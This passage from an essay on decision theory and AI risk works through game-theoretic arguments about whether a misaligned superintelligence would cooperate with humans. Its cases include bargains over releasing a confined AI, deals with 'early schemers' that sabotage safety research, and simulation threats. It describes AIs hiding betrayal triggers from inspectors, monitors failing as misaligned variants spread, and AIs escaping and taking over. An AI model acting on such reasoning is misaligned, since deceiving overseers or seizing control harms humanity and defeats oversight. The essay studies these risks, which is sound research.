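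The assumption of a certain match is very strong. Suppose instead that the other player's choice matches the agent's own with probability *q*, whichever choice the agent makes. An agent following EDT treats its choice as evidence about the other player's and calculates:

- cooperate: *q* × 3 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = 3*q*
- defect: *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 5 = 5 − 4*q*

Cooperating is better when 3*q* > 5 − 4*q*, which simplifies to *q* > 5/7, or about 0.71. At *q* = 0.8, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. At *q* = 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6. (A later section covers experiments on language models told that they resemble each other.)

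The threshold depends on the payoffs. If T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone, an EDT agent cooperates when

*q* > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

The threshold is always above one half, but only slightly when a player gives up very little by cooperating. With payoffs of 3.01, 3, 1 and 0.99, for example, it is about 0.502. A weak correlation could therefore be enough to secure a favour that takes little sacrifice, and the weak sufficiency claim requires no more than that.

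### Lives against paperclips

Few people are indifferent to a partner who would spend three years in prison because of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the developers of FDT, thinks the usual story is misleading because this sympathy changes the payoffs. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a version in which neither side has sympathy for the other. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. Humans can produce the substance only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which wants it for paperclips. Each side gets one chance to seize more of the substance, but seizing it destroys some. The two have never met before and never will again.

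| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | no lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

Giving up a billion lives so that a machine can have two paperclips seems outrageous, and Yudkowsky chose the numbers to have that effect. The maximiser cares as little about the lives as humans do about the paperclips. But both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. By the formula above, an EDT agent on either side would cooperate if *q* were greater than 3/4.

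Two copies of one program would easily pass that test. A human and a superintelligence don't run the same program, so any link between their choices has to come from somewhere else.

### A rock marked "cooperate"

A high rate of matching choices is not enough by itself. The 5/7 result assumes that the other player is as likely to match a defection as to match cooperation, which is often false. Let *a* be the probability that the human cooperates if the machine does, and *b* the probability that the human cooperates if the machine defects. With the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the machine does better by cooperating only if

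3*a* > 1 + 4*b*

A decent person might cooperate 90 per cent of the time, whatever the machine is going to do. If the machine cooperates, the choices match 90 per cent of the time, well above 5/7. But *a* and *b* are both 0.9, so the machine gets 2.7 points on average from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting. Even if *a* is 1, cooperation pays only if *b* is below one half, so the machine has no reason to cooperate with people who would probably cooperate even if it defected.

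Soares makes the same point with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which Omicron replaces the usual predictor, Omega. Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, regardless of what the agent will do, and lets it take either or both. An LDT agent takes both and leaves with $1,001,000. This astonishes a watching CDT agent, who thought that LDT agents take one box, but they do so only when the contents depend on their choice.

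Soares also imagines an LDT agent playing the dilemma against a rock marked "cooperate". The rock cooperates whatever the agent does, so the agent gets 3 points if it cooperates and 5 if it defects, and it defects.

Soares allows an exception when some of the opponents an LDT agent might face care how it treats rocks, because the agent chooses a policy for all of them. In his example, 10 per cent of opponents are rocks, and the other 90 per cent cooperate only with agents that cooperate with them and would also cooperate with a rock. With the payoffs used here, an agent that cooperates with everyone gets 3 points every time. An agent that defects against rocks gets 5 points from each rock but ends up in mutual defection with everyone else, for an average of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The LDT agent therefore cooperates even when it can see that it is facing a rock.

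If rocks make up a share *r* of opponents and every meeting has equal stakes, the agent cooperates with rocks when 3 > 5*r* + (1 − *r*), or *r* < 1/2. Cooperating with a rock loses the agent 2 points, and keeping another opponent's cooperation gains it 2, so if the stakes vary, the total stakes must be higher in meetings with other opponents than in meetings with rocks. Soares thinks the real world is far from meeting this condition. In his view, humans who launch a superintelligence unconditionally are rocks, and the machine would gain an enormous amount by exploiting them. He doubts that many minds elsewhere would punish it for doing so, and he sees nothing especially virtuous about cooperating with a rock.

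### The "smart losers" dispute

Cooperation requires the person's choice to depend on the machine's, so the person would have to work out what the machine is going to do and act on the answer. Programs can sometimes do this. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) studied one-shot dilemmas between programs that can read each other's source code, which lets a program make its cooperation conditional on what it reads. A person could not read a superintelligence in this way. The machine might predict the person perfectly, but that would not make the person's choice depend on the machine's.

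Yudkowsky and Wei Dai have argued about whether a less intelligent player can manage this. The argument began with a short text by Dai, saved online as "smart losers", about why humans are not all much smarter. Dai imagined a large population whose members repeatedly play the dilemma in random pairs. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, and mutual defection gives 0. A lone defector gets 3, and a lone cooperator loses 10. Half of the results become public, apparently at random. Anyone publicly caught defecting against a player in good standing loses their own standing, and others then defect against them. An ordinary player who defects gains 1 point now but has an even chance of losing 2 in every later round, which is usually enough to deter them.

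But smart players can predict which results will stay secret, and they defect in those rounds. If everybody knows who the smart players are, an ordinary player who cooperates with one expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4 points for the round, compared with 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 for defecting. Ordinary players may therefore refuse to cooperate with smart players, which leaves the smart players worse off than ordinary ones.

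In a 2009 comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), the post that introduced UDT, Yudkowsky told Dai to retract the text because "Smart agents win." He argued that ordinary players cannot tell which rounds are secret but can predict what smart players do in them, and that smart players cooperate because they know this. Smart players would lose only to opponents who could not simulate them, wrongly expected them to defect, and could always identify them.

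Dai replied that such opponents had been common throughout the evolution of intelligence. He argued that if ordinary players cannot simulate smart ones, the two players' choices are logically independent, and smart players should defect in secret. A mutant who secretly defected among honest smart players would also prosper. Yudkowsky answered that evolution was irrelevant because organisms do not simulate each other. He said that Dai, however, was running "a very small and simple computation" of a smart player whenever he concluded that smart players defect. Yudkowsky thought Dai was simulating the wrong kind of agent, one that followed CDT.

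Elsewhere in the thread, Yudkowsky said that an agent following his timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT, "will of course defect" against an opponent that uses a different theory and whose choice does not depend on the agent's. He also warned against building an AI that cooperates with strangers out of a human sense of honour. Such an AI would not check whether the other side's cooperation is conditional on its own, so a TDT agent would exploit it.

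### Is building an AI a way of cooperating?

The two men returned to the argument about fifteen years later, in the comments on Soares's post about paperclip maximisers. Dai said that Yudkowsky's early position implied that humans could coordinate with an LDT agent in a one-shot dilemma, as long as they did not mistakenly expect it to defect. For AI, this would mean that if nobody can solve alignment, humans should "cooperate" by building an unaligned superintelligence, which should "cooperate" in return by treating them well. Dai was suggesting that Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the hope that Soares was attacking, and did not endorse the plan himself.

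Yudkowsky replied that he had not realised the discussion was about humans and had never meant players that limited. By a "dumb" player he had meant one that could not predict which rounds were secret but could otherwise simulate its opponents faithfully. He also doubted that he had ever called advanced LDT agents friendly to each other. He thought that they coordinate well with each other, "and not so with us".

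Dai had some grounds for his reading. His text began with differences in human intelligence, and Yudkowsky had described Dai, a human, as simulating a smart player. But in the same comment Yudkowsky had warned that a TDT agent would notice if somebody was miscalculating what it would do, because that person's choice would not really depend on the agent's. So Yudkowsky's theory already required this dependence in 2009. The remaining dispute is over how well Yudkowsky then thought humans could predict such an agent, and Dai thinks he was too optimistic.

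Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to comparing the creation of a superintelligence to a prisoner's dilemma. He argued that humanity cannot base its decision about whether to build one, or which one to build, on how it will later behave. If people build it regardless, he saw no reason for it to treat them well. Dai replied that a prisoner's dilemma does not require players to be able to base their choices on each other's. The original story rules this out, and the idea that they might do so through simulation or logical inference came from Yudkowsky.

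Dai is right about the definition, but that doesn't help humanity. Habryka's claim amounts to saying that *a* equals *b*, in which case the machine defects whatever the game is called. An LDT agent can defect even after considering how it came to exist. If humans would have built it even if it were going to betray them, because they were guessing or because a competitor was close behind, it gains nothing by repaying them. Habryka accepts that the answer would change if humans could reliably predict which AIs would reward them and built only those. The next section examines this possibility through bargains over releasing an AI.

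### How much do two minds correlate?

In 2025, Dai guessed that there is minimal logical correlation even between two humans' decisions. People don't follow clean decision theories, and their choices are also affected by differences in their tolerance for risk, their moral intuitions and their opinions of other people's motives. Dai suspects that if somebody worked out the mathematics of FDT and applied it to a typical human decision, few other choices would depend on that decision beyond those of the same person's copies in other possible universes. LDT would then give humans much the same advice as CDT. He also doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply these theories in practice. If he is right that the decisions of two people with similar brains and upbringings barely correlate, those of a person and a superintelligence are unlikely to correlate more.

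Powerful machines may correlate more with each other. Dai thinks they could eventually simulate one another and adopt decision theories that are easy to reason about, although he expects complications when each tries to commit before the other. In 2009, he doubted that even two AIs would cooperate if neither could see the other's code. He argued that evolution does not produce TDT, so most builders of AIs might not use it, and that a builder who secretly programmed an AI to defect would profit from everyone else's trust. Suppose some opponents follow TDT and the rest always defect. With the payoffs used here, a TDT agent that cannot tell them apart can cooperate and get 3 points from each TDT opponent and nothing from the rest, or defect and get 1 point from every opponent. It cooperates only if more than a third of its opponents follow TDT. Dai expected few AIs of alien origin to follow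 TDT. Yudkowsky thought that many different starting points would lead to TDT, but he left the exact proportion for the AIs to calculate.

A commenter on Soares's post suggested that there may be no one correct amount of correlation for an agent to perceive between its choice and those of other agents. One agent might see its choice as linked to the choices of anything that reasons even remotely along LDT lines, while another might see a link only with near-perfect copies of its own code. The commenter thought, without much confidence, that both designs could be natural and stable on reflection. The amount of correlation an agent perceives would then be a free parameter, like its utility function or initial beliefs.

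If so, two machines could follow the same decision theory, have the same goal, and still treat the same person differently. A machine that saw links everywhere might even treat its later conduct as connected to the human decision to release it. The commenter did not find this reassuring, because such a link would change what the machine does without giving people a way to make it treat them well. The commenter compared the effect to shuffling a deck that was already in random order.

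## A confined AI that offers humans a share of the future

Suppose people could predict how a confined AI would treat them after its release, and they released only AIs that would treat them well. An AI that wanted to get out would then have a reason to be one that would treat them well. The standard model of this kind of bargain is a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car has broken down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises to pay a large reward on arrival for a lift home. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does anything he expects to be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can tell, and leaves him in the desert for the night. Parfit cannot solve the problem by deciding to keep his promise, because nobody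 can decide to do what they know they will not do.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with higher stakes, in which the traveller is dying and values her life at $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and cannot force her to pay, but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Agents following CDT or EDT would keep the money once they were safe, so the driver usually leaves them to die. An FDT agent pays. If the driver believes 99 per cent of honest promises and 1 per cent of false ones, and death counts as zero, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 and a policy of not paying is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The puzzle has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, with the ride in place of the million dollars.

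Philosophers disagree about whether paying is rational. Parfit thought it would be rational for the traveller to make himself trustworthy, but that keeping the promise could still be irrational. Schwarz likewise argues that people who leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent boxes case act irrationally, even though most of them end up rich. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had.

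The dispute matters less for the bargain than one might expect, because a CDT agent that could bind itself to pay before the driver decided would do so, and would also get home. In both cases, the promise is worth keeping only because the driver can predict whether the traveller will keep it. If the driver gave everybody a lift, an FDT agent would not pay the $1,000.

### Half the universe for a release

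Suppose that a paperclip maximiser is confined to a sealed computer and offers humans half of the reachable universe in exchange for its release. The reachable universe is everything that a civilisation starting from Earth could get to before cosmic expansion or somebody else's territory stopped it. Soares expects that a real machine would get out without anyone's agreement, but the bargain is easier to understand if the confinement holds and nobody can manipulate the person in charge. After the release, no one can force the machine to give humans their half.

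Soares argues that the human's decision has to be sensitive to what the machine will later do. His argument is in words, but it is easy to put into symbols. Let *h* be the probability that humans release the machine if it is going to keep its promise, and *t* the probability that they release it if it is going to betray them. If the whole reachable universe is worth 1 to the machine, keeping the promise is worth *h* × ½ and betrayal is worth *t* × 1. Keeping it pays only if

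*h* > 2*t*

For any promised share *s*, the condition is *h*(1 − *s*) > *t*. The hitchhiker gives up only a thousandth of what the ride is worth to her, so the driver need only be very slightly better than chance at spotting liars. If a machine has promised half the universe, humans must be more than twice as likely to release it when it is honest as when it is lying.

| *h* | *t* | Keeping the promise | Betrayal | Choice |
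|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 | keep |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.6 | betray |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.01 | keep |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | betray |

These are the choices of an LDT machine. A CDT machine that had not bound itself would betray in every row, because once it was out, it would only be choosing between keeping half the universe and keeping all of it.

The last row is Soares's own example. A person looks through the machine's code without really understanding it, thinks it looks like the code of an LDT agent, and puts the chance that it will keep its promise at 50 per cent. An even chance of half the universe is a quarter of the universe in expectation. A rival laboratory is about to launch an AI that would give humans nothing, so a quarter seems a good offer, and the person opens the box. But the person would also have released any traitor that looked the same from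 outside. Both *h* and *t* are therefore 1, so the machine keeps everything, and the expected share was zero all along. The person treated the machine's honesty as a fixed fact to guess at, when it depended on how the person was going to decide.

The third row shows that people can be very reluctant to release any machine and still give it a reason to be honest, provided they are much more likely to recognise an honest machine than to be fooled by a dishonest one. If they refuse every machine, they give it no such reason.

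### What humans would have to see

A machine that intends to keep its promise has a strong incentive to make its mind understandable, so that humans can check its intentions, but a machine that plans to break its promise has an even stronger incentive to seem understandable. If the machine's mind is an array of numbers that nobody can interpret, an honest machine can't offer any argument that a dishonest one couldn't copy.

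*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that the actor will follow through, and warns that the ability to make such commitments also makes extortion easier (a later section covers threats). Belief is not enough for a bargain over release, because a machine that can convince anybody of anything raises *h* and *t* together.

Soares also describes a machine that hides a password in an obscure part of its mind. It keeps its bargains with anyone who can find the password and betrays everyone else. Human inspectors might understand most of what they see, miss the password, and conclude that the machine is trustworthy. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such a machine to a used-car dealer who is honest with mechanics. A buyer who values a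 working car at $10,000 and a broken one at nothing should pay $8,000 if the car has more than an 80 per cent chance of working. But a dealer who can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars will bring out a broken one, however many good cars are on the lot.

The inspectors also have to predict how the AI will behave after its release, when it will become far more capable. The AI may be sincere in its promise and still be wrong about what its later self will do. The supplement describes a hypothetical laboratory whose AI will be destroyed, along with humanity, when a reckless competitor launches another AI in two months. The laboratory and its AI both badly want a deal, and the AI may even be able to bind itself. The deal still fails because the humans cannot distinguish an AI that has bound itself from one that is lying or mistaken.

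A competitor's AI can also underbid the humans, whatever share they ask for. One commenter on Soares's argument described a case in which machine A wants paperclips, and a second laboratory will soon release machine B, which wants staples. Humans offer to release A in exchange for half the universe. If A and B can predict each other, A can turn down the offer so that B comes to exist, and B in return fills three quarters of the universe with paperclips and the rest with staples. Both do better than if A had accepted, because A would have received only half the universe and B nothing.

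It is also unclear what the machine should do with the humans' half. Soares uses diamonds as a stand-in for whatever humans want. The description "four carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern" sounds precise but leaves much open, and the request "make me wiser without changing my values, then ask me again" leaves far more open. Labelling examples as good or bad doesn't settle the question either, because people sometimes mislabel bad outcomes that look good. A machine that studied the labels carefully could conclude that they mark whatever people would call good.

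One reader objected that a superintelligence would know what people had meant. It surely would, but humans also need the machine to be bound by what they meant, and they need to be able to see that it is. The commenter who devised the case of the two machines thought that humans could demand a translation as part of the deal. The machine would put their wishes into its own terms and teach them enough to check the result. If that works, specifying what humans want is no longer a separate obstacle, but humans depend even more on being able to verify what the machine tells them. They would also have to see how large a share it was really offering and base their response on that, or it would have no reason to offer a fair one.

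### Could they build an aligned AI instead?

Soares concludes that anyone who could verify such a bargain would not need it. To be sure that a machine will do good things because of a bargain, people have to establish both that it will do good things and that the bargain is the reason. They therefore can't verify the bargain unless they can tell whether a machine will do good things. Soares thinks people who can tell that have a better option. They can keep the paperclip maximiser in storage unless it writes the code of a second AI that they can verify would turn 0.1 per cent of the universe into paperclips and use the rest for what humanity would want on reflection.

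The argument is strong on what humans would have to verify, but weaker on what they could then build. Checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one, and people who could recognise a trustworthy mind might not know how to make one. They could generate machines at random and test each, but perhaps none would ever pass. A bargain gives a capable machine a reason to produce one that does. Soares's option in which humans give up a smaller share relies on this, since the maximiser writes the code to get its 0.1 per cent. Humans are still trading with the first AI, but they don't need to trust its promise because they inspect the second AI before they switch it on.

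Humans may also have to give the AI more than a tiny share. The same commenter pointed out that if humans shelved every machine that refused their terms and tried another, all the machines they might build could foresee this and refuse any offer below half. The machines would divide what they got according to how likely each was to be built, and each would expect more than it would from accepting a tiny share alone. This works unless the humans would rather go without a machine than give up half.

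Soares's argument has another gap, because it is about a machine that spends half the universe on human good. Anyone who can verify that a machine understands human good and will pursue it has solved most of the alignment problem, but a promise to leave one planetary system alone requires much less. A machine that kept that promise would be benign only in the weak sense, and people who had learned to check for that one commitment might still be far from able to build an aligned AI. They would still need to know that the commitment would survive every later change in the machine's mind, which would be very hard. Soares offers his argument as his best guess and says it is not clear to him whether humans could understand an alien mind that well without already being able to build an aligned one.

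### A single star system

A small share should be easier to get. Suppose that humans would certainly release an honest machine, and let *e* be the probability that they would have caught this one if it had been going to betray them. Then *h* = 1 and *t* = 1 − *e*, and the condition for a promised share *s* becomes simply

*e* > *s*

Humans need a better than even chance of catching a traitor to get half the universe. One star system is a share of about 10<sup>−24</sup>, so they could get that much with any chance above 10<sup>−24</sup>. It seems absurd that their chance could be lower.

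Soares thinks they would. The machine doesn't have to decide whether to hand over the share until long after its release, and by then it can study the people who released it. If they never examined the part of its mind that controls this decision, it can find that out from their records, scans of their brains, or the fact that nobody noticed the password. It can therefore adopt a policy of handing over the share only to inspectors who really could have caught it. To bring a probability down to 10<sup>−24</sup>, it needs about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide, since 2<sup>80</sup> is about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. (Soares says about 75.) That is a lot of evidence to gather about one person's state of mind, but a superintelligence with a star system at stake could perhaps do it.

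Humans would probably be much more likely to approve an aligned AI than an unaligned one, and Soares accepts this. But this doesn't help them, because the AI's decision depends on whether these people, given its actual code, would have acted differently if that code had led to betrayal.

The estimate is a guess about what a superintelligence could learn, and the investigation has to use fewer resources than the star system it would save. But the arithmetic supports Soares. The AI needs 20 coin tosses' worth of evidence to deny humans a millionth share, and only 20 more to deny them a trillionth. Another commenter, who agreed with Soares about large shares, still thought it fairly likely that a misaligned AI would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on humans. Part of the case for this is that humans in other branches of reality might compensate the AI, which the next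 section covers.

The commenter with the two machines thinks that small bargains would succeed under three very strong assumptions: the confinement is perfect, nobody can manipulate the humans, and the humans can fully understand any machine that tries to be understood. Humans could then offer the machine a head start. If the next laboratory is six months behind, a machine released today and expanding at nearly the speed of light will always be about half a light year ahead of where the rival would have been. Over cosmic distances, that thin shell of space contains a great deal. The rival cannot offer it, because the rival exists only if the head start has been lost. The commenter guesses that humans who proposed a reasonable split, and refused to be bullied into a worse one, could get one to ten galaxies for the next trillion years.

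This seems right, given the assumptions. But the third assumption gives humans the ability to read the machine's mind, which Soares says they lack. An LDT machine would keep small promises to people who had that ability, but this would be due more to their ability than to the machine's decision theory.

### Deals with weaker AIs

Since 2025, several researchers have looked at bargains with AIs that cannot yet take over. The best-known proposal, *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI is in a poor position because a more capable model will soon replace it and probably won't share its goals. Humans could offer it a reward for revealing that it is misaligned, reporting security flaws, or stopping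 its sabotage of safety research. An AI strong enough to take over would probably ignore the offer.

In these deals, the AI has at least as much reason to worry about being cheated as the humans do. It can't sign a contract or own property, and its developers control most of what it sees. Under the proposal, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees would be legally bound, as far as possible, to represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had done its part. The AI would then have a reason to cooperate even when nobody can yet check whether it has, because it would be paid only if humans were still in control later.

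Other proposals try to make the human side of the deal more reliable:

- In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025), humans sign a legal contract with one another, which a court can enforce, and make personal promises to the AI.
- Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* reserves special tags for statements that a company guarantees to be true, because companies routinely lie to their models in tests. An officer would publish a compliance report every quarter, and the company would keep the weights of deployed models so that it could compensate them later. No law currently protects an AI from fraud, so the policy would depend on the company's reputation and its staff's willingness to report violations.
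- *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that finish quickly. The AI hands over evidence that humans can check at once, and they pay in a form that they can't take back. Money in a bank account would not qualify, since the AI has no legal right to it.

A reader of *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* worried that companies would make human promises less credible by promising AIs resources in a distant future that no company can guarantee. Timing is also a problem. The taxonomy describes a case where AI capabilities jump so fast that developers go almost directly from controlling an AI they don't need to compensate to having one that wants more than they can offer.

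A little experimental evidence comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, they gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, instead of deceiving the experimenters. They also offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money had no more effect than a chance to take the objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The result suggests that a model may respond to being heard, but it is weak evidence about whether payment would influence an AI that wanted power.

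None of these deals needs an unusual decision theory. A CDT agent would accept them for the same reason that it would work for wages, as long as it expected to be paid and had no better option. As the AI grows stronger, it gets better options and becomes harder to punish. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) calculates the punishment needed to keep a population of AIs cooperative when developers copy, modify and retire them. AIs that leave humans a share of resources can avoid being outcompeted by variants that leave nothing only if the expected sanction on those variants is at least as large as the share.

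Suppose the share is 1 per cent of an AI's resources, monitors catch 10 per cent of the misaligned variants, which keep everything, and each one caught loses 20 per cent of its resources. The expected sanction is then 2 per cent, which is more than the share. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, the detection rate falls as misaligned variants spread. Once these variants make up half of the population, the detection rate is 5 per cent and the expected sanction is 1 per cent, equal to the share. Beyond that point, the misaligned variants take over. If nobody can punish a superintelligence, the expected sanction is zero and cannot secure any share for humans.

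## Simulations and payments by a humanity that succeeded

An AI that has taken over has nothing to gain from the people it defeated, but it might gain from people elsewhere, in a world where humanity built an aligned AI and now controls a large part of the universe. If those people reward AIs that spare their humans, and an AI cannot rule out that they are testing it, it might spare its humans to collect the reward. This is the strongest argument that an AI with no concern for people would be benign in the weak sense.

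### Rolf Nelson's promise

Rolf Nelson proposed an early version of this idea in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. He imagined that either a friendly AI or a rogue AI arrives in 2040. The rogue AI's only goal is to compute some number to 400 decimal places, and it prepares to turn the Earth into computing hardware. Nelson suggested that people publicly promise, in 2007, that if the friendly AI arrived, they would have it build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed instead. They would have it feed the copy the observations the rogue would have had and run it until it believed it was about to destroy humanity. If the copy relented, they would let it finish its calculation. Otherwise they would switch it off. A real rogue AI would have read this promise on the internet and could not tell whether it was the original or the copy.

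In a series of blog posts that includes *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson worked out how much the AI would need to doubt that its world is real before it spared people. Suppose complete control of the world is worth 1 to the AI, and control that leaves people reasonably free is worth 0.999. If the AI assigns probability *p* to being in a simulation, taking everything is worth 1 − *p*, because a simulated copy that does so gets nothing. Sparing people is worth 0.999 whether or not the AI is in a simulation. The AI therefore spares them if *p* is greater than 0.001.

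Under what Nelson called the Open Promise, nobody would have to find the best promise in advance. People who had succeeded would ask an AI which promise would have helped most, then keep it as if they had made it, using no more than a hundred-thousandth of their resources. Nelson noted that the scheme could fail if the rogue AI destroyed the world before considering that it might be in a simulation, if its makers had programmed it to believe that its world was real, or if it cared only about things outside any simulation. He thought that people would need to be pretty lucky for the scheme to work, but that it might be worth trying.

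Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture", meaning the influence that the simulation hypothesis could have over an AI that takes it seriously. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the AI directly and argues that it is probably in a simulation with an unknown number of levels, whose makers are testing its benevolence to humans.

### Ten planets for one

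The most detailed version comes from Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. It has five steps:

1. Humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe.
2. It uses a small fraction of its resources to simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over the world. If software is not convincing enough, humanity can use real planets under a sky of fake stars.
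3. When an AI takes over in a simulation, the simulators watch what it does. They want it to stop anyone from building a rival AI, leave people unharmed, and then rewrite its own code so that it and its successors let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
4. An AI that does all this receives ten planets in the real universe. One that harms people, or starts testing whether its world is real, gets at most a server to run on.
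5. An AI that takes over in the real world cannot tell that it is not in one of these simulations, so it behaves in the same way. Afterwards it can conquer the rest of the universe. It will become more and more confident that its world is real, but by then it has already bound itself to leave the Earth alone.

Matolcsi would reduce the ten-planet payment in proportion to how many people the AI killed while taking over, but would still pay two planets to an AI that left some humans permanently alive and free.

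Suppose the AI wants only paperclips and believes with probability *p* that it is in such a simulation. If it spares its humans, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one if it is not. Sparing them pays when

10*p* > 1 − *p*

which simplifies to *p* > 1/11, or about 9 per cent. For a reward of *k* planets, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1), so a reward of 999 planets would bring it down to Nelson's 0.001.

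The value of *p* depends on how often humanity succeeds and how many simulations it then runs. If humanity succeeds in a fraction *f* of the worlds like this one, and runs *n* simulations in each of those, then

*p* = *fn* / (*fn* + 1 − *f*)

In one of Matolcsi's examples, humanity succeeds half the time and runs two simulations each time it does, so an AI that has just taken over should think it has a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. If humanity succeeds only 1 per cent of the time, ten simulations per success bring *p* to 9.2 per cent, just above the threshold.

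### Why the simulations may not matter

Putting this value of *p* into the condition 10*p* > 1 − *p* gives 10*nf* > 1 − *f*. The product 10*n* is the total number of planets that each successful humanity pays out. If K stands for that total, sparing people pays when

*f*K > 1 − *f*

The number of simulations doesn't matter if the total payment is the same. A million simulations that pay ten planets each have the same effect as one that pays ten million planets.

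This is why Matolcsi regards the proposal as a form of acausal trade between worlds where humanity succeeds and worlds where it fails. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, such worlds exist as branches of one reality, each with a weight that plays the role of a probability. The AI gives up a planet in the branches it controls in return for more planets in the branches people control. Both sides can gain because the AI values every planet equally, while many people would gladly give up ten distant planets to save the only one with people on it. Nobody deceives the AI about what it stands to gain, despite the post's title.

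An AI following EDT or UDT would therefore not need to think it was in a simulation. The successful humans would only need to predict its behaviour accurately and pay accordingly. Habryka called the simulations "mostly a distraction" for this reason. Matolcsi keeps them because he thinks there is a decent chance that the first AI to take over will follow something like CDT. A CDT agent ignores payments that depend on a prediction made in another branch. But if it might be in a simulation, sparing people might cause the payment, so it has a reason to spare them. Without the early change to its code, it would break the deal as soon as it was sure that its world was real. A UDT agent would not need that change, because it would keep to the policy that looked best before it found out whether its world was real.

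The argument can thus work under any of the main decision theories, provided that somebody is willing and able to pay enough.

### The price of a delay

An AI that spares humanity probably gives up more than a planet. The fastest way to start conquering the universe might be to turn the whole Earth into factories for space probes, which would make it uninhabitable. An AI that avoids this starts later, and during the delay the expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay loses three galaxies, or about one part in five billion of the reachable universe.

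During the delay, expansionist aliens could claim territory that the AI would otherwise have taken. Matolcsi argues that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would probably have reached the Earth by now. He concludes that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million of the territory it could otherwise claim. The loss might be much smaller, because the AI could build its factories on Mars, or might need the time anyway to make sure that it could control its own probes. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI by about a month.

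Habryka thinks leaving humans alive would also endanger the AI, because each extra year would give them time to build a rival. Matolcsi accepts that an AI might be very violent until it was secure, but doubts that hunting down everyone in Argentina would be an important part of taking over.

### How rare can success be?

The table applies the condition *f*K > 1 − *f* to these costs. It shows how much a successful humanity would have to pay before an AI elsewhere would break even, assuming the reachable universe is the same size in every branch.

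| How often humanity succeeds | Payment if sparing people costs one planet | Payment for a year's delay, no aliens | Payment for a year's delay, with aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 planet | 1 part in 5 billion | 1 part in 100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 99 planets | 1 part in 50 million | 1 part in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100,000 planets | 1 part in 50,000 | 1 part in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about a billion planets | a fifth of everything | ten times everything |

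The trade requires few resources if success is merely unlikely, but becomes impossible if success is rare enough. Soares thinks it may be that rare. He points out that a reasonable person's estimate of a 20 per cent chance of success does not mean that humanity succeeds in 20 per cent of branches, because the person may not know whether alignment is too hard for a civilisation like this one. If it is, humanity fails in nearly all branches. In one case Soares considers, humanity is 75 quantum coincidences away from success, each with even odds. Success then has a weight of 2<sup>−75</sup>, or about one in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and everything the survivors owned could hardly buy a single star for the humans in branches where humanity failed.

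Matolcsi thinks the future is less settled than that. For instance, a war over Taiwan could halt computer chip production, or some government could legalise the genetic enhancement of intelligence. He also sees no reason to count only branches that split off today. A civilisation that split off 200 years ago could make the same offer, as long as it was similar enough for the AI to predict the offer.

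He and Greenblatt also argued that Soares's position was inconsistent with his career choice. Which children are born depends on quantum events. If all the quantum events of the past few decades could change humanity's chances by no more than 2<sup>−75</sup>, then neither could the birth of any one safety researcher, and Soares would do more good by buying mosquito nets against malaria. Greenblatt supposed instead that Soares's existence had lowered the risk of a takeover by one part in ten billion, which is about four trillion times 2<sup>−75</sup>.

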